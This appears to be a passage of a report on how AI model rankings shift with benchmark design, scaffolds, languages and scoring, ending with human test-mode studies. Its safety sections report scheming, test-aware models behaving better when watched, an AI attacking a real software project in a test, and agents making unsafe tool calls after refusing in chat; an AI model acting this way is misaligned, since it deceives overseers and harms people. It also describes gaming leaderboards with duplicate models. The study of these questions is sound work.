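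Votes can differ between languages because of the judges' taste, but also for other reasons. For example, a model may write poor Hausa, and people who write in Hausa may ask about different things. The cause may not matter to someone choosing a model for Hausa speakers, but the ranking needs enough votes in Hausa. Some countries collect their own votes. Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, offers about 137,000 decisive votes in French on 116 models, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). The study notes that even this ranking measures preference, not factual accuracy.

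Language and culture can also change how models rank on tests with fixed answers. *Global MMLU* (2024) translated the MMLU exam questions into 41 other languages. Human reviewers checked 2,850 of the questions and marked 792 as culturally sensitive, meaning that answering correctly requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Questions about American history are typical examples.

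The researchers ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the remaining, neutral ones. An average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the neutral ones. The largest move was five places, in Malagasy. Large models moved less than mid-size ones.

This comparison overstates the effect of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the full ranking. The culturally sensitive questions make up only 28%, and rankings based on fewer questions change more by chance. The subjects also differ, with 56% of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities and only 3% from science and technology. *Global MMLU* includes a smaller version with 200 questions of each type per language. It reports that results there were still more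 volatile on the sensitive questions, so sample size probably doesn't explain the whole difference. All 14 models are long out of date.

### How weak models can reorder the leaders

Many leaderboards combine tasks by averaging each model's ranks. This prevents a task with widely spread scores from dominating the result, but it makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. In this invented example, A and B are the strongest of four models.

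| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 62% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 85% | 84% | 70% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 50% | 45% | 68% | – | 2.67 |
| D | 40% | 42% | 65% | – | 3.67 |

With only A and B, A wins two of the three tasks and leads. C and D are much weaker overall, but both score between A and B on the third task. Adding them moves A from second to fourth on that task, which puts B in the overall lead. A's and B's answers haven't changed, so their average scores are still 80.0% and 79.7%, and a leaderboard that averages scores would still put A first.

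Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt showed in 2024 that adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can reorder its leaders, which a developer could exploit. Huang and colleagues cite work by Perlitz and colleagues on a related method, which ranks models by the average share of rivals they beat. With this method, submitting many slightly weaker versions of a model raises its rank, because the original beats all of them.

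Bradley-Terry ratings have a similar weakness. Khalaf and colleagues point out that adding a duplicate of one model can change the order of the others when preferences are circular. Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 55% of the time, and every pair receives the same number of votes. A wins 52.5% of its votes, B 50% and C 47.5%, so A has the highest rating.

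Now C's developer adds an exact copy of C. B usually beats both versions and A usually loses to both, so B's share of wins rises to 53.3% and A's falls to 50%. B is now first, although voters still prefer A to B in direct comparisons. If preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, voters could not usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the copy would not change the ranking.

Removing models can also affect the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which draws on 2 million comparisons of 243 models, examines Arena's practice of retiring models. Chen and colleagues summarise its concern as being that old votes no longer represent present performance as prompts change and models retire. For example, two models that were never compared directly may be ranked relative to each other based on votes against the same retired model. If one was compared with the retired model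 when people mostly asked for poems, and the other when they mostly asked for code, the ratings treat two quite different comparisons as the same.

### Items that favour a family of models

An item's difficulty and discrimination, as estimated with item response theory, also depend on the models in the sample. An item that separates small models well may fail to separate large ones because they all answer it correctly.

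In principle, the method allows for this. If its assumptions hold, one item is harder than another by the same amount whichever models take the test. The assumptions fail if, for example, the Qwen models have been trained on a kind of item that the Llama models have not, because the estimated difficulty then depends on how many Qwen models are in the sample. Research cited by Zheng and Yang found that estimates can also be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities are unusually distributed.

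Zheng and Yang found that many near-tied models from different families changed places when scored only on the items with the least differential item functioning (DIF). Any shorter test would reverse some near-ties, so they also drew 1,000 random halves of each benchmark with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The table gives the share of near-tied pairs that changed order.

| Benchmark | Half with the least DIF | Typical random half |
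|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, choosing items by DIF reversed a larger share of the near-tied pairs than choosing them at random, by 17 to 29 percentage points. It made no difference on WinoGrande.

Family differences explain only part of this. Near-tied models from the same family also changed places about 10 points more often than they did with random halves, and the excess was 7 to 18 points larger for models from different families. No family gained on every benchmark, so the results do not suggest that benchmarks generally favour one family, such as Llama or Qwen.

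The pattern on the first four benchmarks persisted when Zheng and Yang left out each of the five families in turn, but they could not explain it. Two AI models compared 250 high-DIF items with similar ordinary ones, without knowing which was which, and found no consistent difference in content. Across all pairs of models from different families, including those far apart, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order.

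### Short benchmarks and stronger models

Some shortened benchmarks predict a model's full score from its results on a few items. Researchers usually choose those items and the prediction formula using models already tested on the full benchmark, so the method can fail for a new model that is stronger than all of them.

Suppose a benchmark has 800 ordinary items and 200 very hard ones, and every existing model fails all the hard ones. Those 200 items don't distinguish the existing models, so a method that shortens the benchmark by selecting informative items will leave them out. Two new models then each solve 790 of the ordinary items, but one solves 60 of the hard items and the other solves 140, so their full scores are 85% and 93%. The short test predicts about 79% for both, because it contains no hard items and its formula counts them all as failed. It therefore misses an 8-point gap between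 the two models that buyers are most likely to be comparing.

The formula can fail even if the short test includes some hard items, because it relies on patterns among older models. For example, older models that are strong in algebra are usually strong in geometry too. A new model with different training may not follow these patterns.

A random sample of items avoids this problem because its average is an unbiased estimate of any model's full score, however strong the model. But with 100 random items and a true score of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is too large to separate models with similar scores. Evaluators who need a shorter test can run each new leading model on the full benchmark to check the shorter test's prediction before relying on it.

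### Can AI models have norms?

Publishers of school tests often report how a child scored compared with a group of other children, called the norm sample. For example, a child might score higher than 84% of the sample. A similar figure for an AI model would require a representative sample of models, but it isn't clear what that sample should represent. Developers constantly release new models and withdraw old ones, and one company may publish many nearly identical versions. A model that beats 84% of this year's models might beat only 40% of next year's without having changed.

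New kinds of models can also make the test itself unsuitable. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns that a test valid for one population may not be valid for another. His example is a dog, which would score zero on an intelligence test designed for people, partly because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

One reply is that a ranking doesn't need norms. If two models answer the same items and the score is a plain average, we can see which scored higher without knowing how a typical model would do. Norms are needed only to judge whether a score is good for an AI model in general.

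Burden also recommends measuring capability in terms of what a system can handle. For example, an evaluator could report the largest maze that a system reliably solves. That figure does not depend on how other systems did or how many easy mazes the test contained. But the evaluator needs to understand what makes a task difficult, which is much easier for mazes than for legal advice.

Evaluators can also keep a scale steady by using fixed reference models, which don't have to be typical of any population as long as they stay the same. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to correct for rising standards, which reduced the average monthly increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. But a reference model eventually becomes too weak to be useful. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model rated 600 points higher would win 97% of their contests, and one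 rated 800 points higher would win 99%, so evaluators have to keep adding stronger references as models improve.

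## Do safety rankings hold when the test changes?

The order of models on safety stays almost the same under some test changes but reverses under others, especially when models have to take actions instead of giving answers, or when another benchmark tests a different kind of safety. Part of the difficulty is that "safest" can refer to several properties, and a model may have some of them without the others.

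### What safety benchmarks score

Most safety benchmarks score one of these properties:

- Refusal: the model receives harmful requests, and the score is the share it declines. Over-refusal benchmarks use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and penalise the model for declining.
- Bias: BBQ, a widely used benchmark, contains short scenes about people. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.
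- Sycophancy: the user describes their views and then asks for an opinion. A sycophantic model gives the answer that the user seems to want.
- Resistance to planted instructions: an agent reads a web page or email in which an attacker has hidden a command, and the test records whether it obeys.
- Misconduct under pressure: an agent has a target that it can reach more easily by breaking a rule, such as falsifying a record.

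In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on dozens of benchmarks and found that those that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal. A model that refused every request would be the extreme case, ranking first on refusal and last on over-refusal. Even if both rankings are perfectly reliable, they can therefore put different models first for safety.

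### One study, three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores hold when a model runs inside a larger program. Gringras gave six leading models from February 2026 a total of 2,617 items from four benchmarks: BBQ, a set of sycophancy questions, TruthfulQA (questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions), and a mix of harmful and harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. An AI judge scored the responses to the XSTest and OR-Bench requests. The other three benchmarks were multiple choice, so software could read the answers.

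Each model answered every item directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, for up to five rounds.
- The critic scaffold has a second copy of the model check the first answer for bias, sycophancy and other faults, after which the model may revise it once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call to the model, and combines the results in a final call.

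Gringras kept 60,112 of the 62,808 answers. Most of the rest were sycophancy answers that came from an older Gemini model by mistake, so Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy score.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. Results differed widely between models. The table gives the share of sycophancy items on which each model resisted the user's opinion.

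| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

ReAct and the critic kept all five models in the same order. Map-reduce reversed the order of three of the ten model pairs, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.4. Opus lost 16.8 points and fell from first place to third. Llama 4 gained 18.8 points, the largest change in the table, but stayed last because it had started 21 points behind the next model.

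Under map-reduce, the bottom four models are within 3.6 points of one another. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order of these four could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2's lead over Opus is 13.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

A possible cause is that the models copied details about the user into their sub-questions. On half of the items, Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Opus resisted sycophancy on 18.7% of those items, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 copied such details about half as often. Gringras found this pattern after the experiment and presents it as an association, since the items that prompted the copying may also have been more likely to elicit sycophancy.

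Map-reduce also changed the ranking based on average scores across the four benchmarks. It reversed the order of four of the ten pairs among the five models with complete results, one of them by only 0.3 points. Opus stayed ahead of the other four, but its lead over the next model shrank from about 12 points to 2.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

When asked the BBQ item about Maria and John directly, the model receives three options, including one for when the answer can't be determined. Under map-reduce, an initial call might turn the item into sub-questions such as "Who is stronger?" and send each to a separate call, known as a worker. The worker doesn't receive the original question or its options, so it may name someone. The final call receives both the original question and the workers' answers, and may follow those answers.

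Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs to check whether this happened. Labels such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the input questions, but in none of the prompts to the first worker, 3 of the 148 prompts to the second and 5 of the 125 prompts to the third.

He then built a version that added the options to every worker's prompt and ran it on 100 items from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA. The table shows how many items each model answered safely.

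| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models and none of it for Llama 4. It also recovered most of the original ranking. Under ordinary map-reduce, Llama 4 had risen from last place to third, ahead of Mistral and DeepSeek. With the options back, Mistral was again ahead of Llama 4, and DeepSeek trailed Llama 4 by only two answers.

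The missing options therefore probably explain much of the reordering on these two benchmarks. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction alone may have helped. Gringras did not run this version on the sycophancy items, so these results cannot explain why Opus fell there.

The instructions inside a scaffold can affect models just as unequally. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only the strength of the bias warning in the reviewing calls. Compared with direct answers, the strongest warning lowered Opus's BBQ score by 2.3 points and Mistral's by 22, mostly because models answered "cannot be determined" when the passage did contain the answer. Yet only one of the 15 pairs among the six models changed order, and Mistral's large loss changed no rankings because it was already last.

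### Multiple choice and open answers

Because the options were missing, Gringras tested the effect of format separately. He gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open form. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones. A positive change in the table means a higher score on the open version.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open answer | Average change | Change by model |
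|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | +2.9 to +32.9 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | +3.3 to +9.2 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | −11.0 to −7.0 |

When the answer options were removed, scores on 30 TruthfulQA items rose by 5.7 points, and the safety scores as a whole rose by roughly 5 to 20 points. Scores on MMLU, the capability benchmark, fell, as they usually do when a model can no longer find the answer by elimination.

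On sycophancy, the format also changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on open answers. Mistral also overtook DeepSeek.

The change of leader may be specific to these 70 items. On the full set of 500 multiple-choice sycophancy items in the main study, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%. If Gringras had given all 500 in both formats, Opus might have led in both. The difference in how the format affected the two models is harder to attribute to chance, because removing the options raised Opus's score by 30 points more than GPT-5.2's, while the standard error of a score on 70 items is about 6 points.

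The cause of the interaction is less clear. Showing a model a flattering option may make it more likely to choose that option, but the AI judge may also have scored more leniently than the software, especially for some models. GPT-5.2 rescored 200 answers and agreed with the original scores 90% of the time, but those answers came from the main study, not the format test. Gringras writes that blind rescoring by people would be a stronger check.

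Minor scoring rules can also favour a model. Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering. When Gringras set the software to score the last answer in a reply, Llama 4's BBQ score rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores barely changed. He built most of his software with help from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and recommends repeating the study with software built another way.

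### Can one safety score rank the models?

Gringras also estimated the generalizability coefficient (G) for a combined score, averaged over the four benchmarks and the four ways of running each model. G was 0.251, which would mean that stable differences between models account for about a quarter of the variation in their average scores, so a buyer could not rely on a ranking based on those scores.

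However, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the data fit a worthless ranking and a very good one about equally well. The estimate uses only five models, and leaving one out can change it drastically. G also varies with the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models, and 0 if the answers that Gringras discarded are put back. The study therefore doesn't establish whether a combined safety ranking is reliable, which is a good reason not to base a decision on one.

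The interaction between model and benchmark made up 59% of the variation that Gringras analysed, which suggests that models changed places mostly because the benchmarks tested different properties. He projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. That larger set would help someone who wants an average over many kinds of safety, but a bank worried about planted instructions would still do better with a ranking based only on how well models resist them.

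### Four benchmarks for agents

The disagreement is even greater between benchmarks for agents. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four such benchmarks, which covered three risks: carrying out a user's harmful request, obeying planted instructions, and breaking rules to reach a goal. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94.

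Four unrelated rankings give a W of 0.25 on average, because some agreement arises by chance. A W of 0.10 is lower than that, and it implies a slightly negative average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks:

*average correlation = (4 × 0.10 − 1) / (4 − 1) = −0.2*

The p-value means that random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. It does not prove that the true agreement is zero, because the test could easily miss weak agreement. With 12 models and four rankings, W has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.26.

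Imprecise scores could also hide agreement between benchmarks. If a benchmark has few test cases, or many models get the same score, its ranking is partly arbitrary. Comparing two versions of the same benchmark helps to distinguish imprecision from a real difference between risks. ODCV-Bench, for example, tests misconduct in 40 scenarios. In one version the agent is explicitly instructed to achieve an outcome, and in the other it only has an incentive to. If both versions rank the models similarly but other benchmarks rank them differently, imprecision is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

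The risks differ enough to explain a low W. An agent that follows its user's instructions very strictly may ignore a command hidden in an email and, for the same reason, carry out a harmful request from the user. It would rank high on a benchmark for the first risk and low on a benchmark for the second, even if neither benchmark is fragile. The result is still a strong reason not to choose the "safest agent" from a single benchmark.

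Little direct evidence exists on whether agent-safety rankings hold under smaller changes. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks and found none designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves the same way when a request is reworded. They also cite Hopman and colleagues, who studied scheming, in which an agent secretly works against its developer's wishes, and found that removing a single tool lowered its rate from 59% to 3%. When rates are that low, a test needs many runs to distinguish one model from another.

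### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

A model that refuses in chat to help with a fraud may still transfer the money if it has a payment tool. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: an ordinary chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message to a model with tools that added pressure to comply. Half of the requests were harmful, which gave 384 matched sets of three harmful prompts for each model.

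In chat, an AI judge decided whether the model had refused. For the versions with tools, 20 fixed rules defined unsafe actions, such as retrieving protected data or leaving out a required authorisation. The table shows results for five open-weight models, without the added pressure.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on harmful requests | Unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat |
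|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |

Qwen3-14B nearly tied for first at refusing requests in chat but came last with tools, where it acted unsafely on more than half of the requests it had refused. Five of the ten pairs of models changed order between the first two columns, so tau is 0. In this sample, the chat ranking did not help predict which models would act safely.

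The order changes partly because some models use tools more often than others. Command R had the fewest unsafe calls, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A company might reasonably reject it for doing too little, even though it ranks first on this measure of safety.

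The results also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. With neutral instructions, Llama acted unsafely on 37% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Mistral on 25% of those it had refused. With a safety reminder, Llama's rate fell to 11% and Mistral's to 23%, which reversed their order. Each figure comes from at most 128 requests, so these rates are less certain than those in the table.

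The versions with tools named specific tools, so their wording differed from the chat messages. Some of the difference in results may come from the wording instead of the tools. The models are also smaller and mostly older than the leading commercial ones, which may behave more consistently.

### New prompts and other languages

Refusal rankings can change even when the models only have to reply in text. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) updated a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests based on laws and government policies. AI models rewrote the old English prompts to make them more realistic, added prompts for 21 new risks, and translated everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Naphade then gave each of 14 models 2,680 prompts, two per language for each of 335 risks. An AI judge gave 1 point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive answer, and none for compliance.

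GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores are useful to customers who buy the same filtered service, but they do not show how the models themselves would respond. Naphade also did not measure how many harmless requests the filters block.

Among the other 12 models, switching from the 2024 prompts to the new English prompts reversed the order of 15 of the 66 pairs, a tau of 0.55. Kimi K2 fell from second place to seventh as its score dropped from 0.81 to 0.62. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 0.20 and went from sixth to tenth. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed first and Mistral Large last. The old prompts had been public for two years, so some models may have learned to refuse requests written in that style. The new prompts also differ in content and realism, and Naphade's results don't show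 which of these factors changed the rankings.

Adding the other languages changed the order less. Six of the 66 model pairs reversed and two became ties, which gives a tau of about 0.8. These figures understate the effect of language because English prompts make up a quarter of the multilingual set. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages. On those languages alone, it would fall from fourth place to about tenth. Several other models scored within 0.03 of one another, so swaps among them mean little.

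The overall order also depends on how much weight each kind of request gets. Grok 4.3 came second of the 12 models, with an overall score of 0.72. It scored 0.94 on misinformation, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0, but only 0.30 on adult content, where Gemini scored 0.72.

### Shared concepts and shared scoring

If safety benchmarks measured what their names suggest, two benchmarks for the same property should rank models more alike than two for different properties. Desai and colleagues tested this with 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and calculated the Spearman correlation between model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. Their main analysis used 48 of the benchmarks. They excluded four because the best models scored too close together and four because scores depended mostly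 on whether models followed the answer format.

Rankings from different benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations between rankings were near zero or negative.

A shared scoring method sometimes predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the correlation between each pair from whether they shared a concept and whether both or neither used an AI judge. The coefficient was 0.53 for shared scoring and −0.06 for a shared concept. Both mattered when they also separated multiple choice from short written answers, with coefficients of 0.28 for shared scoring and 0.14 for a shared concept.

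This result is limited evidence of judge bias. Almost all the refusal benchmarks used an AI judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so the effect of using a judge is hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal. The most informative case is SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark whose ranking resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the judged refusal benchmarks. But that could be because choosing the safer of two options is a different task from declining a request. The judged benchmarks also did not all use the same judge.

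Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark agreed more than their rankings for the same kind of bias across different benchmarks. A model's rank therefore depended more on how researchers had built the test than on whether it measured gender or racial bias.

Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were also closer to those on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A model may answer "John" to the question about the gym because of a stereotype or because it misreads the text, and either error lowers its BBQ accuracy. This matters because Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model. They acknowledge that low agreement between benchmarks may also reflect real variety within a concept, since a model can be fair about gender and unfair about race.

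### Models that recognise a test

A safety test can also reorder models if some of them recognise it and behave better as a result. Suppose that Model A breaks a rule in 10% of runs, whether or not it recognises a test. Model B breaks it in 2% of runs when it recognises a test and in 20% when it does not. If Model B recognises the test in 80% of runs, its measured rate is:

*0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%*

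Model B ranks as safer than Model A, but in real use, where there is no test to recognise, it breaks the rule twice as often.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during an earlier test. The institute ran the scenario with that model and others. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone does not show whether they had become safer or behaved well because they suspected a test.

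A remark about being tested doesn't prove that the suspicion changed the model's behavior. Comparing runs with and without such remarks doesn't prove it either, because the runs may differ in other ways. A better check is to make the same scenario more or less realistic and see whether the gap between models changes, though this works only if the models detect the difference. In the institute's replay, telling the original model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate.

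Recognising a test can also affect how a model does on capability tests, but it is probably a bigger problem for safety tests, because the model may only have to refrain from doing something to pass. On a mathematics test, it would still have to solve the problems.

### Are safety rankings less stable than capability rankings?

The comparison by Desai and colleagues suggests that safety rankings hold less well than capability rankings when the test changes. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. The difference was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models do not account for it.

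But capability benchmarks for different concepts agreed about as well as those for the same concept, so much of their agreement seems to come from general ability. General ability tends to rise with size, and the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Safety has no equally strong common factor. Developers decide how cautious to make a model, and a large model can be more or less cautious than a small one. If safety benchmarks measure different properties, their rankings should show low agreement, even if each ranking would hold up if its own test were repeated.

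A fair comparison of safety and capability benchmarks would change both in the same way. Gringras's format experiment comes closest. Removing the answer options changed the five models' MMLU scores by amounts within 4 points of one another, while the changes differed by 30 points on sycophancy but only about 6 on BBQ. The experiment covered five models, one capability benchmark and at most 70 items from each benchmark, which is too little to support a general rule.

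Some capability rankings are also very fragile. In Parupudi's experiment with prompt formats and scoring methods, tau averaged 0.42, lower than the 0.55 between the old and new prompts of AIR-BENCH. The models and the changes were different, so this comparison doesn't settle which kind of ranking is more fragile. Safety benchmarks do agree with one another less than capability benchmarks do, but the evidence has not yet shown that a ranking on one clearly defined safety property is more fragile than a ranking on one clearly defined capability.

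## What happened to rankings of people when the format or setting of a test changed?

Psychologists and education researchers changed the materials, settings and equipment of human tests long before anyone ranked AI models. Some of these changes reversed the order of the groups being compared, but more often the order mostly held while the gaps between groups grew or shrank. The clearest reversals happened when the new version relied on something one group had practised much more than the other.

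Most of these studies compare the average scores of groups, such as countries or school districts, so they provide less evidence about how individuals rank.

### Wire, clay and rice

In a 1979 study, the psychologist Robert Serpell compared how well Zambian and English children copied patterns in several materials. The English children did better with pencil and paper, the Zambian children did better with wire, and the two groups did about equally well with clay. Many Zambian children made toy cars out of scrap wire, while the English children had spent more time drawing.

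In every material, the children had to look at a pattern and reproduce it. If the test had measured a general skill at perceiving patterns, one group should have done better throughout. A psychologist who used only pencil and paper would have concluded that English children perceive patterns better, but would have reached the opposite conclusion using only wire.

Irwin, Schafer and Feiden had reported a similar effect in 1974. They asked American undergraduates and illiterate Mano rice farmers in Liberia to sort either samples of rice or cards printed with geometric shapes into groups, then to sort them again by a different feature. The farmers sorted rice better than cards, while the students did the opposite. A test that used only cards would therefore have overstated the students' advantage in sorting.

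Familiar materials do not always improve test performance. When Zinacanteco people in southern Mexico sorted flowers and unfamiliar rods, they did no better with the flowers, and flower sellers had no advantage in sorting them. Participants sometimes grouped flowers by colour less well than rods, because colour did not matter when they put bouquets together. People benefit from practising the particular judgement that a test requires, which they may not do when they handle the objects every day.

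### Arithmetic in the market and at a desk

In a study published in 1985, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann tested the arithmetic of five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil, in two settings. They first approached the children as customers and asked what various purchases would cost. The children answered 98% of these questions correctly. When the researchers later gave them similar sums as a formal test, the children solved 74% of the word problems and 37% of the sums presented without a story.

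The errors came from a change of method. A 12-year-old coconut seller worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by adding 30 and then 5 to the price of three, 105, to get 140. Asked to calculate 35 × 4 at a desk, the same child tried the method taught in school. The child multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, wrote 0 and carried the 2, but then added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, and got 200.

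This study found a large fall in average scores, but it cannot show whether the ranking changed because it had no comparison group. Children who did not work in markets might have done just as badly at the desk.

In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in India, using far larger samples. Researchers posed as customers and bought unusual quantities so that the child sellers could not rely on memorised prices. A typical customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, which comes to 37 rupees, and then pay with a 200-rupee note. The researchers also tested schoolchildren from nearby areas who had no experience of selling and played the seller in a pretend market.

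The table shows the results from Delhi. The first three rows come from one study of 400 working children and 200 schoolchildren, and the last two come from a later study with different children.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real for working children and pretend for schoolchildren | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Five imaginary sales described by the researcher, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
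| Written division, as in school | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| A story about buying two vegetables, no paper | 36% | 1% |

The order of the two groups reversed between the market tasks and the school tasks. In the last two rows, the schoolchildren lead by 14 percentage points on plain sums, and the working children lead by 35 points on a story problem about a boy who goes to market with 200 rupees. The researchers chose this story because both groups would find it familiar. Schoolchildren often meet such stories in class, and working children do the same calculation every day.

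The second row shows that the schoolchildren did very well on imaginary sales when they had paper and unlimited time. 74% of them used the paper, and many worked slowly, for instance by writing out a multiplication as a long addition. In the later study, the researchers took away the paper and set a time limit, and only 10% of the schoolchildren gave the right change in the pretend market, while 85% of the working children got both the price and the change right in their real sales. The conditions of the test therefore affected the order as much as its subject did, so the results don't show a simple contrast between school and market.

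A further experiment changed only the wording. Some children got bare additions and multiplications (say, 11 × 43), and others got the same numbers in a concrete situation (say, the price of 11 items at 43 rupees each). The concrete version raised the working children's score from 64% to 72% and lowered the schoolchildren's from 78% to 73%. The schoolchildren still ranked first, but their lead shrank from 14 points to 1.

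Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Paying the children for correct answers made no detectable difference in either group. Encouraging the working children, or starting with market problems to put them at ease, seemed to lower their stress without improving their answers to abstract sums.

The schoolchildren were also a full grade ahead on average, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference market work caused. But the ranking reversed whatever the cause. A shopkeeper hiring an assistant and a school filling an algebra class would need different rankings of these children, and neither could get the right one from the other's test.

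### PISA moves to computers

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Governments follow its country rankings closely. In 2015, 58 countries gave the test on computers and 15 kept using paper.

In an earlier trial, in 2012, pupils in 32 countries and cities took one mathematics test on paper and another on computer. John Jerrim of the UCL Institute of Education compared the results, and Schools Week, a British education newspaper, reported that scores in a third of the countries differed by more than 10 points between the two tests. Shanghai's score was 50 points lower on computer, the largest drop. Shanghai came first on paper, with 613 points to Singapore's 573, but Singapore came first on computer, with 566 to Shanghai's 562.

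Within countries, the computer test also widened the gap between boys and girls and narrowed the gap between the richest and poorest pupils, according to Tes, another British education publication.

The 2012 trial cannot show how much of this the computers caused. Pupils usually took the paper test in the morning and the computer test in the afternoon, so they may have been tired or bored during the computer test. The two tests also had different questions, so a country whose pupils were strong in the paper test's topics could have lost points even if both tests had been on paper.

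The 2014 field trial for PISA 2015 had a better design. It randomly divided the pupils in each school between paper and computer and gave both groups the same questions, apart from one set of new computer-only items. The OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* describes how the organisers then adjusted the scores. In simplified form, the chance that a pupil answers an item correctly depends on:

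*pupil's ability − item's difficulty − computer shift for that item*

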